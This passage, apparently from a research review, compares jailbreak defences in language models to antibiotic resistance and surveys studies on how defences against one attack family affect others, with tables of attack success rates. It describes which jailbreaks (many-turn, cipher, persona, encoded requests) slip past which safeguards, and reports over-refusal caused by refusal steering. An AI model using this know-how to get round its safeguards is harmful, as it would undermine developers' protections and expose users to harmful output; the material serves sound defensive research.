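The drawbacks of resistance also have different consequences in bacteria and language models. When the antibiotic is gone, faster-growing bacteria tend to replace slow-growing resistant ones, so the resistance can fade without anyone intending it. A patched model stays as it is until the developer changes it. If users complain about refusals, the developer may loosen the patch or decide to keep it.

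If the attack is the bacterium in this comparison, evading a defence can make the attack less useful to the attacker. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model, a question that it refused in plain text but responded to when the question was encoded. The decoded answer was mostly nonsense, so the attacker got past the refusal but learned nothing. They attribute this to the model's small size, which suggests that attackers will lose less by encoding their questions as models improve.

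### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers design their patches, whereas mutations in bacteria arise by chance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the basic method as searching for inputs that break the model and then training on them. A developer can include several jailbreak families in this training, along with harmless requests to limit over-refusal. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because people choose what to reward. Training is also more precise than breeding, since each step adjusts the model's parameters directly, without waiting for a useful mutation to arise.

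Unlike bacteria, developers can also test a patch before releasing it. If they measure the model's whole vulnerability profile and find that the patch has created a new weakness, they can discard that version and try another.

Both advantages depend on what the developer chooses to measure. Aminoglycosides can select for *E. coli* with weakened pumps because the pumps don't protect against those drugs. Similarly, if a developer trains and tests against only one jailbreak family, nothing preserves the model's resistance to the others. Defences should therefore create new weaknesses less often where developers test against many families, but good design alone is no reason to expect such weaknesses to be rare.

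If we compare attacks to bacteria, the differences mostly favour the attacker. Attackers share what works, much as bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another on plasmids (small rings of DNA), but attackers can also plan. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how they revise a prompt after each failure and gradually learn where a defence's boundaries lie. In its tests, two defences lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack only from 50% to 39.9% and 35.2%. An attacker who knows of two defences can look for a change that beats both, while bacteria depend on such a mutation arising by chance. A trade-off that delays resistance in bacteria for weeks may therefore delay an attacker for much less time.

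Attackers also keep their old jailbreaks when they move on to new ones. If bacteria lose their resistance to drug 1 while evolving under drug 2, drug 1 works again, which is part of the case for alternating antibiotics. Williams-King and colleagues point out that bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks, and that one simple way of overriding the instructions given to OpenAI's models worked for 22 months. Vörös, in *Locking it down*, a post from the security company Sophos, compares jailbreaks to the precomputed tables that attackers use to crack stolen passwords. An attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and reuse it on many products built on the same model. A developer who retires an old defence therefore can't assume that attackers have forgotten the jailbreaks it blocked.

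### What others have compared

Searches of arXiv and the web found no work that applies cross-resistance or collateral sensitivity to jailbreak defences, though they could have missed a paper listed only in a medical database. The closest comparison is in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), an economist's study of whether populations of AI agents can keep serving human interests as they evolve. It compares agents to bacteria, and compares the know-how they pass on in text and files to plasmids.

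Chassang draws two lessons for defences from the use of antibiotics. Doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones, and agents may similarly learn from weak safeguards how to get around them. Doctors also hold some antibiotics in reserve, so a developer might keep some monitoring models out of general use to prevent agents from adapting to them. Both lessons rely on the version of the comparison in which the attack is the bacterium. Chassang recognises that the comparison's main limit is that AI agents can reason ahead, and suggests that insurgents may be a better comparison in that respect.

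Three other works draw on medicine, but none is about how resistance to one attack affects resistance to another. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, studies Fleming's 1945 warning about penicillin as an example of early action on a new danger. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) models the spread of attacks among agents as an epidemic, with immunity that wears off. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, also take the immune system as their model, but warn that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while one failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

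Cybersecurity is a better guide than bacteria to how attackers behave. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers added random noise to their images to evade filters, and how defenders then built new filters to catch those images. It calls this kind of contest reactive, as opposed to a proactive one in which the designer tries to anticipate the next attack. Williams-King and colleagues see the same reactive pattern in jailbreak patches, which they call "bandaids" because each covers one attack and may leave similar ones working. They add that defenders cannot stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences.

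They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled designs, which now looks too simple. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading model, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies attributes the increase to investment in engineering, and finds that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks.

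Cybersecurity can also remove a whole class of weakness by design, which medicine cannot. About 70% of reported software vulnerabilities are memory errors, and programmers can avoid nearly all of these by choosing a programming language that does not allow them. Williams-King and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for language models is to strictly separate the developer's instructions from the user's text. This could stop users from overriding the developer's instructions, but it would do less to stop them from persuading the model that a harmful request is legitimate.

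These lessons from cybersecurity mostly concern remaining gaps. Collateral sensitivity raises the further possibility that the patch itself made another attack easier.

### What biology can and cannot tell a developer

Researchers can borrow methods from microbiology to measure side effects. They can test every defence against every jailbreak family, and repeat the training several times to see whether the side effects recur. They can also measure the time or money that a jailbreak requires. This is a closer counterpart to the MIC than the attack success rate is, because it can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%. On the logarithmic scale that microbiologists use, the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is log₂(420/10), or about 5.4 doublings. This figure compares different models, but a developer could calculate the same thing for one model before and after a patch.

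Biology also suggests hypotheses to test. A patch may protect against several families of jailbreaks if it acts on something they share. Its side effects may change with further training, as the side effects of resistance did when bacteria became more resistant to tetracycline. They may also differ between a simple chat and an agent with access to tools, since the side effects of resistance can depend on where bacteria grow. Roemhild and Andersson cite an experiment in which *Acinetobacter baumannii*, another cause of hospital infections, became sensitive to cephalosporin antibiotics as it evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin, but only when it grew in biofilms, the layers that bacteria form on surfaces.

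But developers cannot use biology to estimate how often patches create weaknesses. Even in bacteria, the ratio of shared resistance to collateral sensitivity varies from about 1.5 to 1 in one laboratory map to 14 to 1 in hospital data. The ratio depends on which mutations arise, which ones survive and how researchers count the effects, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same in models that developers train on chosen examples. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar objection to broader comparisons between evolution and AI. It accepts that these comparisons may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but argues that direct evidence from trained models now far outweighs them.

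## Why would a defence against one attack affect the others?

The answer depends partly on whether a defence can change the model's behaviour or can only block. Suppose that a developer adds a filter that only blocks, and tests it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. If a family had an attack success rate of a before, and the filter misses a share m of the attempts that would have succeeded, the new rate is

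a′ = a × m

Because m cannot be more than 1, the filter cannot raise the success rate of any family. A measured rate may still rise a little by chance, since models often give different answers to the same prompt. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten answers to each of about 10,000 jailbreak prompts in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. For nearly one prompt in five, at least one answer received the lowest possible harmfulness score and at least one received the highest.

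Luo and Han list six kinds of defence. Only the two that are guards, which block inputs or outputs, offer this guarantee. The other four can change the answer to any request.

### When a filter can still make things worse

Some defences called filters rewrite messages instead of blocking them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested paraphrasing each message before the model reads it, as a defence against machine-optimised attack strings on three early open models. On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack. On Guanaco-7B, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without an attack. Alpaca-7B answered 95% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, so paraphrasing could do little to protect it.

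None of these rates rose, but a paraphrase could help an attack succeed by dropping the words that would have made the model refuse. That might be why Niloy and Rahaman found that slightly more attacks succeeded against Mistral-7B with a rewriting step, unless the rise was just chance.

A blocking filter can also give the attacker information. The guarantee covers a fixed set of prompts, but real attackers revise their prompts after each failure. The filter could not help an attacker who had unlimited attempts, because it never makes a failing prompt work. But an attacker with only ten attempts might learn from a block notice which wording to change, and so find a working prompt sooner than they would have from the model's own refusals. It is an open question whether this ever helps attackers more than the blocking hinders them.

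Finally, developers may drop other protection because they trust the filter. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes one such case, an early design that defended only the requests a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful test requests, which then reached the model with no defence. The final design protects every request and also checks the model's answer.

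A developer could make the same mistake with training. Imagine a model that gives in to 10% of many-turn attacks, behind a filter that misses 80% of the successful ones, so that 8% get through. Users complain about refusals, and the developer loosens the model's training because the filter is there. If the model alone now gives in to 30%, then 24% get through, which is more than twice the rate before anyone added a filter. (These numbers are invented.)

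### Why protection might spread

A patch that changes the model could protect it against many families if those families all interfere with the same part of its computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a candidate for that part. They gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless instructions, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations:

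r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Adding the direction r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the part of the activations along r mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. If every jailbreak works by suppressing this direction, a patch that makes the direction harder to suppress should help against all of them.

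Research on machine-optimised strings gives some support for this. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* finds that the further a string pushes a model away from its refusal direction, the better the string tends to work on new prompts and models.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measured how each type of jailbreak changed a model's activations on average, and called this change a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one of these vectors from the activations while the model processed 20 successful examples of each type. On all four models, each tested on 12 to 14 types, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, whichever type the vector came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the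 effect. Even the vector from machine-optimised strings, which look nothing like the other types, stopped every jailbreak on the three models where they tried it.

This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, but it doesn't cover standard ciphers or many-turn conversations, two of the jailbreak families most likely to work differently. Each vector may also have simply pushed the model towards refusing everything.

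Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They computed 11 separate refusal directions for matters such as hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Many of the directions were quite different, and some were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. A patch that works this way would appear to protect against every family of attack, but much of that protection would come from over-refusal.

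Other evidence comes from jailbreaks that work on more than one model. Angell and colleagues ran 33 types of jailbreak on 20 open models and compared how the models represent harmless prompts. They counted two models as similar if prompts that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. All the very similar pairs shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs.

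Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity was the cause by training three models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This made each imitator more similar to the model it copied, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the original. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general, not just gaps in their safety training.

This concerns whether one jailbreak works on different models, but a developer wants to know how different jailbreaks are related on the same model. Two families of jailbreak could exploit different features even if all models share those features. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, suggests that at least one family works differently from the others. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred to other models far more often than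 ciphers did, probably because ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. A defence against personas may therefore do little to stop ciphers.

### Why it might not

A model can answer a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but does not refuse. Training a model to recognise harm in disguised text would help with the first failure but not necessarily the second.

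Researchers have found signs that some jailbreaks make a harmful request look safe to the model, while others work even though the model represents the request as harmful. *JailbreakLens* (2024) used probes to check whether a model's activations marked a prompt as safe or harmful. Some families of jailbreak, including certain fictional framings and requests hidden in code, looked safe at every layer of the network. With others, such as prompts refined by a second model, the probes detected harm in the deeper layers. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a finding that models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, but according to Ball and colleagues, the study behind that figure covered only two types of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues tested more types and found that effective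 jailbreaks usually did make a request look less harmful to the model, although a larger drop did not clearly mean a more effective jailbreak.

*HARC* (2026) offers an explanation for jailbreaks that work even though the model still recognises harm. In the two models it studies most closely, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are almost unrelated in some layers, so a prompt could suppress one without affecting the other. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions, which could give jailbreaks several directions to suppress.

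Kirch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that jailbreaks differ. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, then trained probes to predict from the models' activations whether each attempt would succeed. When trained on all 35 methods, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two.

Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. On four of the five models, average accuracy was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe, when guessing would give about 50%. In an earlier version of the study, where exactly half of the test prompts for each method were successes, accuracy on Gemma-7B still fell from 93% to 64% for the simplest probe. The probes therefore learned little from the other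 methods that helped with a new one.

The fifth model, Ministral 8B, was an exception, with averages of 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues say it had no dedicated safety training. Perhaps safety training removes the weaknesses that many jailbreaks share and leaves a different one for each, but one model is not enough to tell.

Jailbreaks may have something in common even if a probe fails on new methods. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features, and some of their results hint at one. Although they had trained the probes on jailbreaks, using the best ones to steer the models away from compliance cut the rate of answering plain harmful requests from 21% to about 5% on average, with little loss of general ability.

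The results of Ball and colleagues and of Kirch and colleagues are also compatible, because Kirch and colleagues looked for what predicts that a jailbreak will work, while Ball and colleagues looked for what stops it. Jailbreaks could influence a model in many ways and still all have to prevent the same final step, refusal. In that case, a patch that strengthens refusal would protect against a broad range of jailbreaks but cause more over-refusal, while a patch that helps the model recognise one kind of disguise would protect against fewer jailbreaks but cause less over-refusal. Neither patch would necessarily make another jailbreak more successful.

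### How a trade-off arises

A defence against one attack can weaken the defence against another when both depend on the same limited resource. For example, a detector might score each request from 0 to 1 on both how dangerous the topic sounds and how strange the text looks. It multiplies each score by a weight, initially 0.5, adds the results and blocks the request if the total is above 0.55.

Attack A is a smoothly written request on a dangerous topic, and attack B hides its topic in text that looks very odd. A pharmacist also sends a harmless request about overdoses, written as notes full of abbreviations.

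| Request | Topic | Strangeness | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40, passes | 0.58, blocked |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60, blocked | 0.36, passes |
| Pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50, passes | 0.50, passes |

Attack A gets through, so the developer changes the detector's weights to 0.8 and 0.2. This blocks A but now lets B through. A test that included only A and the pharmacist would make the change look like a complete success.

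Whether the patch has created a weakness depends on what the detector is. If it is a separate filter, B would also have passed with no filter, so the patch has only removed some of the old filter's protection. But if the weighted total stands for the model's own decision to refuse, the original model refused B and the patched one does not, so the patch has created a weakness. Meng and colleagues report a possible counterpart in real models, "conflict-entangled" neurons that affect two kinds of risk in opposite ways.

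No other weights would solve the problem at this threshold. The pharmacist's two scores each equal 0.588 times A's score plus 0.441 times B's, so the pharmacist's total combines A's and B's totals in the same way. If A and B both total more than 0.55, the pharmacist's total must be above (0.588 + 0.441) × 0.55, or about 0.57, and the detector blocks that request too.

The trade-off between A and B exists only because the developer wants to let harmless requests through. A developer who can accept more over-refusal can keep the original weights and set the threshold to 0.39, which blocks both attacks but also blocks the pharmacist's request.

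Using a feature that both attacks share removes the trade-off without this drawback. Suppose the detector also estimates how much harm a full answer would do, and gives 0.9 to each attack and 0.1 to the pharmacist's request. If the developer keeps the original weights and adds this score with a weight of 0.3, the totals become 0.67 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.53 for the pharmacist's request. The detector then blocks both attacks and lets the harmless request through. It therefore matters whether jailbreaks share something that harmless requests lack. A shared refusal direction would not be enough by itself, because Joad and colleagues found that pushing along such directions also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

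A more flexible rule that blocked any request with either score above 0.6 would also work, since it would stop A and B and let the pharmacist through. Neural networks can learn rules like this. The example therefore shows how a simple detector can face a trade-off, but it doesn't show that a language model must.

### A proof that robustness can conflict

In some cases no classification rule, however flexible, can avoid the trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for a simple model of classification in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They studied image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. Researchers usually defend a classifier by training it on examples of one kind of change, and earlier studies had sometimes found that this made it more vulnerable to another.

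In their model, each input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each of which is random noise with an average of yη, where η is a small number proportional to 1/√d.

Suppose that there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, but their sum averages +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so together they identify the class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker can make one of two kinds of change:

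- a tiny change to every feature, of at most 2η (here 0.06);
- any change whose total size across all features is at most 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

An attack that changes every feature by a tiny amount can turn the sum of the weak features from +300 to −300, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An attack that can change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands only the first attack, and one that relies on the weak features withstands only the second.

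Even a cleverer classifier could not resist both attacks by combining the strong and weak features. Suppose one attacker shifts all the weak features of a class +1 input down by 0.06. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak features now look like those of class −1. If the other attacker reverses the strong feature of a class −1 input, that input also has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features typical of −1. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same statistical distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is wrong for one of them. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

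Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker result for tiny changes to every feature combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. A classifier can withstand the rotations and shifts by ignoring every position they could move the strong feature to, but it then has to rely on the weak features.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Both attacks must be large enough to reverse the features they target, and every useful feature must be vulnerable to one of them. With smaller attacks, a classifier can sometimes withstand both. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that their invented data are much simpler than real images, so the proof does not show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

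Their experiments showed a real but usually smaller loss of accuracy. They trained classifiers on several attacks at once, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The error rates of these classifiers were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of classifiers trained on each attack separately. The worst result was on digits with three kinds of noise, where accuracy under attack was only 52%. Training had partly disabled the method that generated the practice attacks, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was until the researchers tried attacks that worked differently.

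Later researchers reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it. In 2020, for example, Maini, Wong and Kolter used a better method to train a classifier for small photographs against three kinds of noise at once. It still identified fewer than half of the images correctly when the attacker could choose whichever kind worked best.

These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. The proof depends on exact limits on how much an attacker can change an input, but in a jailbreak the attacker can rewrite a request completely, as long as the answer is still useful. An attacker can also change every pixel of an image slightly, but has to replace, add or remove whole words or characters in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* points to a similar difference in models that accept both images and text. These models all receive text as a sequence of discrete units, but each converts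 images into continuous values in its own way, which may be why image jailbreaks seldom transfer between them.

The most important difference is that a jailbreak has to leave some of the harm in place. In the proof, the attacker can make an input of one class indistinguishable from an input of the other. But a disguised request for dangerous instructions is useful to the attacker only if the model understands it and gives those instructions. The answer then contains the harm, whichever family the jailbreak belongs to, and a check on the answer may find it.

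The proof is more relevant to requests that are truly ambiguous. A student and an attacker can ask exactly the same question about a pathogen and need the same answer. A defence that sees only the conversation cannot tell them apart, so the developer has to choose between refusing the student and helping the attacker.

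## Does defending against one kind of jailbreak protect against the rest?

A defence against one kind of jailbreak usually gives some protection against others, but the amount varies widely. Attacks similar to the one the defence was built to stop tend to lose most of their effectiveness, while attacks spread over many turns of conversation often keep much of theirs.

### Thirteen attacks against five defences

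One of the widest comparisons is in the survey by Xu and colleagues, who ran 13 attacks against five defences on two small open models, using one defence at a time. They report the relative fall in the attack success rate:

defence success = (a − a_d) / a

Here a is the rate without the defence and a_d is the rate with it. A score of 100% means that the defence stopped the attack completely, and 0% means that it had no effect. These are the scores for seven of the attacks on Llama 3 8B:

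| Attack | Reminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised string (LLM-Adaptive) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Request refined by a second model (PAIR) | 78% | 0% | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| Request written by a second model (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 99% | 0% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Many-turn conversation (ActorBreaker) | 62% | 52% | 46% | 2% | 24% |
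| Request in another language (MultiJail) | 95% | 72% | 49% | 51% | 78% |
| Cipher (CipherChat) | 100% | 22% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Request framed as a coding task (CodeAttacker) | 93% | 93% | 100% | 31% | 29% |

The reminder is an extra safety instruction in the system prompt. Llama Guard is a language model that screens the user's message, and Hidden State Guard screens the activations that the message produces. Aligner is a second model that rewrites the answer. Circuit Breakers retrains the model to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers.

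Llama Guard stopped the machine-optimised attack completely, but did nothing against the two attacks in which a second model writes the request. The machine-optimised attack always leaves the original harmful question in the prompt (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreakRadar*), so a filter has something to recognise. *DoubtProbe* (2026) suggests that other attacks are harder to filter because a filter has to interpret a message to judge it, and role-play or a change of framing interferes with that interpretation.

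Circuit Breakers worked well against all three of these attacks, but it cut the success rate of attacks spread over many turns of conversation by only 24%, and more than half of those attempts still worked.

Hidden State Guard gave the broadest protection. It cut 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models, and the exceptions on both were many-turn conversation and requests in other languages. Plots of the activations suggest a reason. Early in the network, prompts from different attacks form separate clusters, but near the end they all lie in one region, away from harmless prompts. A classifier that works on the later activations can therefore treat many attacks alike. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained mostly failed on unfamiliar attacks, but they had the harder task of predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed.

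These scores would overstate cross-protection if the guard's training data included similar attacks. They may also miss some over-refusal, because Xu and colleagues checked for lost usefulness with questions on logic, mathematics and American football, which are unlikely to make a cautious guard refuse.

Protection also depended on the model. On Llama 3, the reminder cut the success of every attack by at least 62%, and of one persuasion attack by 94%. On Mistral 7B, it cut the success of that persuasion attack by only 1%. Xu and colleagues think this is because Mistral's weaker safety training gave the reminder less to reinforce. Aligner worked better on Mistral against attacks spread over many turns of conversation, cutting their success by 65%, compared with 2% on Llama 3.

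None of the 130 results shows an attack becoming more successful, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Five results are exactly zero, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether they recorded rises as zero. Llama Guard can only block, so its two zeros mean that it missed every successful prompt. The other three belong to the reminder and Aligner, which can change answers for better or worse. An exact tie can happen by luck, but three make it quite possible that the grid shows some small rises as zero.

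The models are also old, since this version of Mistral dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Without any added defence, the machine-optimised attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both. When tested with the same requests on two models from 2025, it never worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash but succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B.

### Protection that follows shared text

Chu and colleagues tested 16 attacks against eight added defences and averaged the results over up to nine models. Here, too, the same filter's effectiveness varied widely between attacks. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut the success rate of the same machine-optimised attack from 87% to 0%. Against an attack in which a second model tries many versions of a request, it cut the success rate only from 65% to 59%.

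Prompt-Guard also stopped almost every attempt that used well-known jailbreaks from the internet, and it did equally well against several automated attacks that start from such prompts. A taxonomy based on search method would put these automated attacks in different families, but they were all easy to filter because their prompts look alike. A defence can therefore protect against several families at once if their prompts share the text it detects.

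A filter for improbable text protected against two otherwise unrelated attacks. It cut the success rate of one type of machine-optimised string from 57% to 9% and that of requests in Zulu from 30% to 4%, but had no measurable effect on the other 14 attacks. It caught both because a language model trained mostly on English gives gibberish and Zulu a low probability. The filter would presumably also block many harmless questions in Zulu.

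The same defence can perform very differently against the same attack in different studies. Llama Guard cut the success rate of the machine-optimised attack by at least 99% on both models Xu and colleagues tested, but Chu and colleagues found that it fell only from 87% to 50%. The choice of harmful questions may explain some of the difference. Chu and colleagues included subjects such as political campaigning, which many companies' usage policies forbid but a safety filter may not count as unsafe.

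### From one attack to its close relatives

Training a model on one attack and testing it on another gives a clearer measure of how far protection spreads. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with machine-optimised strings in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They mostly studied classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email, so an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The classifiers they trained to resist attacks ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

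Each round of training consisted of attacking the current classifier, adding 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and training the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

The training always placed the attack string at the end of the text, and it also protected classifiers of every size against a weaker search method that placed its string there. The researchers also tested the search method used in training with the string in other positions. When they moved it slightly forward, to a point 90% of the way through the text, large classifiers kept most of their resistance but small ones kept much less. When they moved it to the beginning, most of the benefit of training disappeared and no classifier resisted reliably, though they ran this test only once for each classifier because it required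 a lot of computation.

Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. Training small classifiers on random strings reduced the success rate of attacks with optimised strings from above 95% to below 75%. Larger classifiers gained less from the same training.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, found that developers can widen the protection by creating their own variations of an attack. They simulated a developer who has just discovered six jailbreak strategies, including a cipher, a many-turn attack and one in which a second model refines the request. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write 1,000 imitations that made various harmful requests. They then retrained Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and on harmless messages.

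The retrained guard cut the success of new attempts with the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the success of altered versions, such as a cipher attack with a different code, by 93.6%, which left 16 times as much of the original success (6.4% compared with 0.4%). Without the imitations, the average success rate over both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote search patterns that matched the known jailbreaks. This defence cut the success of those attacks more than 15-fold but held up less well than the retrained guard against altered versions, presumably because a small change to an attack can remove the text a pattern matches.

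These results concern protection within families, because the researchers trained the guard on an example of every strategy. Even some of the altered attacks were partly familiar to the guard. For instance, the altered many-turn attack also disguised its text, and the guard had trained on disguised text from the cipher attack. The researchers prepared all the attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design an attack to get around it.

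### From one family to another

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their defence on an attack from a family they had left out of training. The defence learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that let each word draw on earlier ones. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

The defence was trained on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and one kind of machine-optimised string, along with an equal number of harmless requests. It was then tested on six more attacks. Five used other kinds of machine-optimised string, and in the sixth a second model refined the request. The table shows how often OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, failed to reject each attack.

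| Attack | In training? | No defence | After 15 harmful examples | After 60 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | 31% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | Yes | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| One kind of machine-optimised string | Yes | 65% | 5% | 1% |
| Five other kinds of machine-optimised string | No | 48–72% | 3–9% | 1–3% |
| Requests refined by a second model | No | 70% | 18% | 8% |

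The defence worked almost as well on the unfamiliar strings as on the kind used in training. It also gave substantial protection against requests refined by a second model, although more of those got through. But when training used only 15 harmful examples, hand-written jailbreaks remained the most successful attack, even though five of the examples were of that kind. Five is probably too few to represent prompts that people write in many different ways.

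Some apparent cross-protection is over-refusal. Obidov and colleagues also retrained all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The retrained model rejected 99% of attacks, up from 87%, but answered only 4% of ordinary requests, down from 99%. AttentionSwitch rejected slightly more attacks and still answered 98% of ordinary requests. A lighter form of retraining protected this model against hand-written jailbreaks but made several of the unfamiliar strings more successful than with no defence.

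A model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared 13 open models that had learned to refuse in different ways. Some had only been fine-tuned to imitate good answers, while others had also been trained to favour better answers over worse ones, which is called preference optimisation. The models that had only been fine-tuned refused a range of harmful requests but were highly vulnerable to machine-optimised strings.

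The preference-optimised models were much harder to attack, even with strings optimised directly against them. On Llama 2 13B, such strings raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. The training method may explain only part of the difference, because the comparison is between different models, and the developers of several preference-optimised ones had also paid people to look for weaknesses.

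Xu and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen 2.5 7B before and after retraining it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They used the same requests in the attacks. Retraining cut the success rate of a template-based attack from 87.5% to 6%. The success rate of many-turn conversation fell only from 78.5% to 60%, that of requests refined by a second model fell from 51% to 50%, and two other attacks became more successful. The model still answered many of the requests it had trained on when they were presented in a different form.

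Xu and colleagues also report large average falls for Mistral 7B and for a new set of requests. But their table has the same 13 figures for the retrained Mistral on the old requests as for the retrained Qwen on the new ones. At least one column is probably a copying error, so the averages are unreliable.

Protection against unfamiliar attacks also depends on which attacks developers include in training. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on the basic manipulations found in two or three of five attacks, then tested it on other attacks. The defence protected especially well against unfamiliar attacks after training on one attack that wraps a request in another task and one that hides it in code. It protected less well after training on one that uses a second model to refine requests and one that reverses the order of text. Both combinations contained two attacks, so the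 difference came from the choice of attacks, not their number. The first pair may have covered more of the manipulations that other attacks reuse.

### Why many-turn attacks are different

Many-turn conversation was the hardest attack to stop in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. No defence cut its success by more than 65% on either model. For each of the other 12 attacks, at least one defence cut success by 87% or more on each model.

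By 2024, researchers had noticed that defences that worked against single messages could fail over a longer conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert testers attacked four defences through an ordinary chat interface and were far more successful than six automated attacks. Their successful jailbreaks filled 537 conversations. The testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had been trained to unlearn it. Most developers at the time tested their defences with single messages, so they had not seen these weaknesses.

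One reason, Xu and colleagues point out, is that most safety training uses short exchanges with a single request, so long conversations are unfamiliar to the model. Another is that many defences treat each message separately, so they miss attacks in which every message looks harmless by itself. *THRD* (2026) compares its own many-turn defence with two single-message defences that do not track risk from one turn to the next.

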